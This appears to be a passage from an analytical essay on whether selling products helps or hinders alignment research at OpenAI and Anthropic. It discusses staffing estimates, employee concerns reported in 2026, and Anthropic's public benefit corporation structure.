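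Alignment research does not need a product on sale. A single lab that does such research without one is enough to show this, however unusual its founders and investors, and OpenAI's own experiments of 2017 are another counterexample. It is more plausible that alignment research on the biggest models needs large sums of money, and sales are one of the few dependable ways to raise them.

Comparing the two labs can't show what determines how much safety work a lab does. OpenAI had about 145 researchers in 2022, by Hilton's estimate, and 30 of them, roughly a fifth, worked on alignment. Anthropic had only about 40 employees in total that spring. Daniela Amodei described safety research there as wrapped around every project to build more capable models, so no comparable fraction is available. Even with one, we couldn't isolate the effect of having a product, because the labs also differed in their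 leaders, funding and age. Their staff were also self-selected, since those who most wanted to concentrate on research had left OpenAI. To find out how much the product mattered, we would need many labs that differed in little else.

The product may have had opposite effects on different parts of OpenAI's safety research. It gave the company a commercial reason to keep training models on human feedback. It may have drawn people away from subjects such as interpretability, but nobody has published figures that would separate this effect from that of Olah's departure.

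### Sales and safety in 2026

Both companies have had products since March 2023, and staff at each now describe similar conflicts. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, summarises an Axios report based on more than two dozen anonymous interviews. Employees at both companies worried that their unreleased models were becoming too powerful to release safely, and had begun to suspect that their leaders were too intent on winning the race to care. Some wanted to stop training new models. People who agree to such interviews are probably less happy than their colleagues, so the report is better evidence that the conflict exists than of how many employees share these fears.

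Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 employees. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wanted to show that careful AI development could succeed commercially, and so get companies to compete on safety. Both could be right, since Nolan's sources were describing what success had done inside Anthropic, while the spokesperson was describing how it could lead other labs to take safety more seriously.

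After Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and not to bend to "business or political pressure". The company had made a similar choice in 2022 when it held back the first Claude, but at that time it had new money from investors and no revenue to lose. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, it can put its stated mission ahead of profit with less risk of a shareholder lawsuit. In her 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Daniela Amodei gave the example of a model that the company wanted to study further while a shareholder wanted it on the market. The legal structure would allow Anthropic to wait in such a case but would not require it to.
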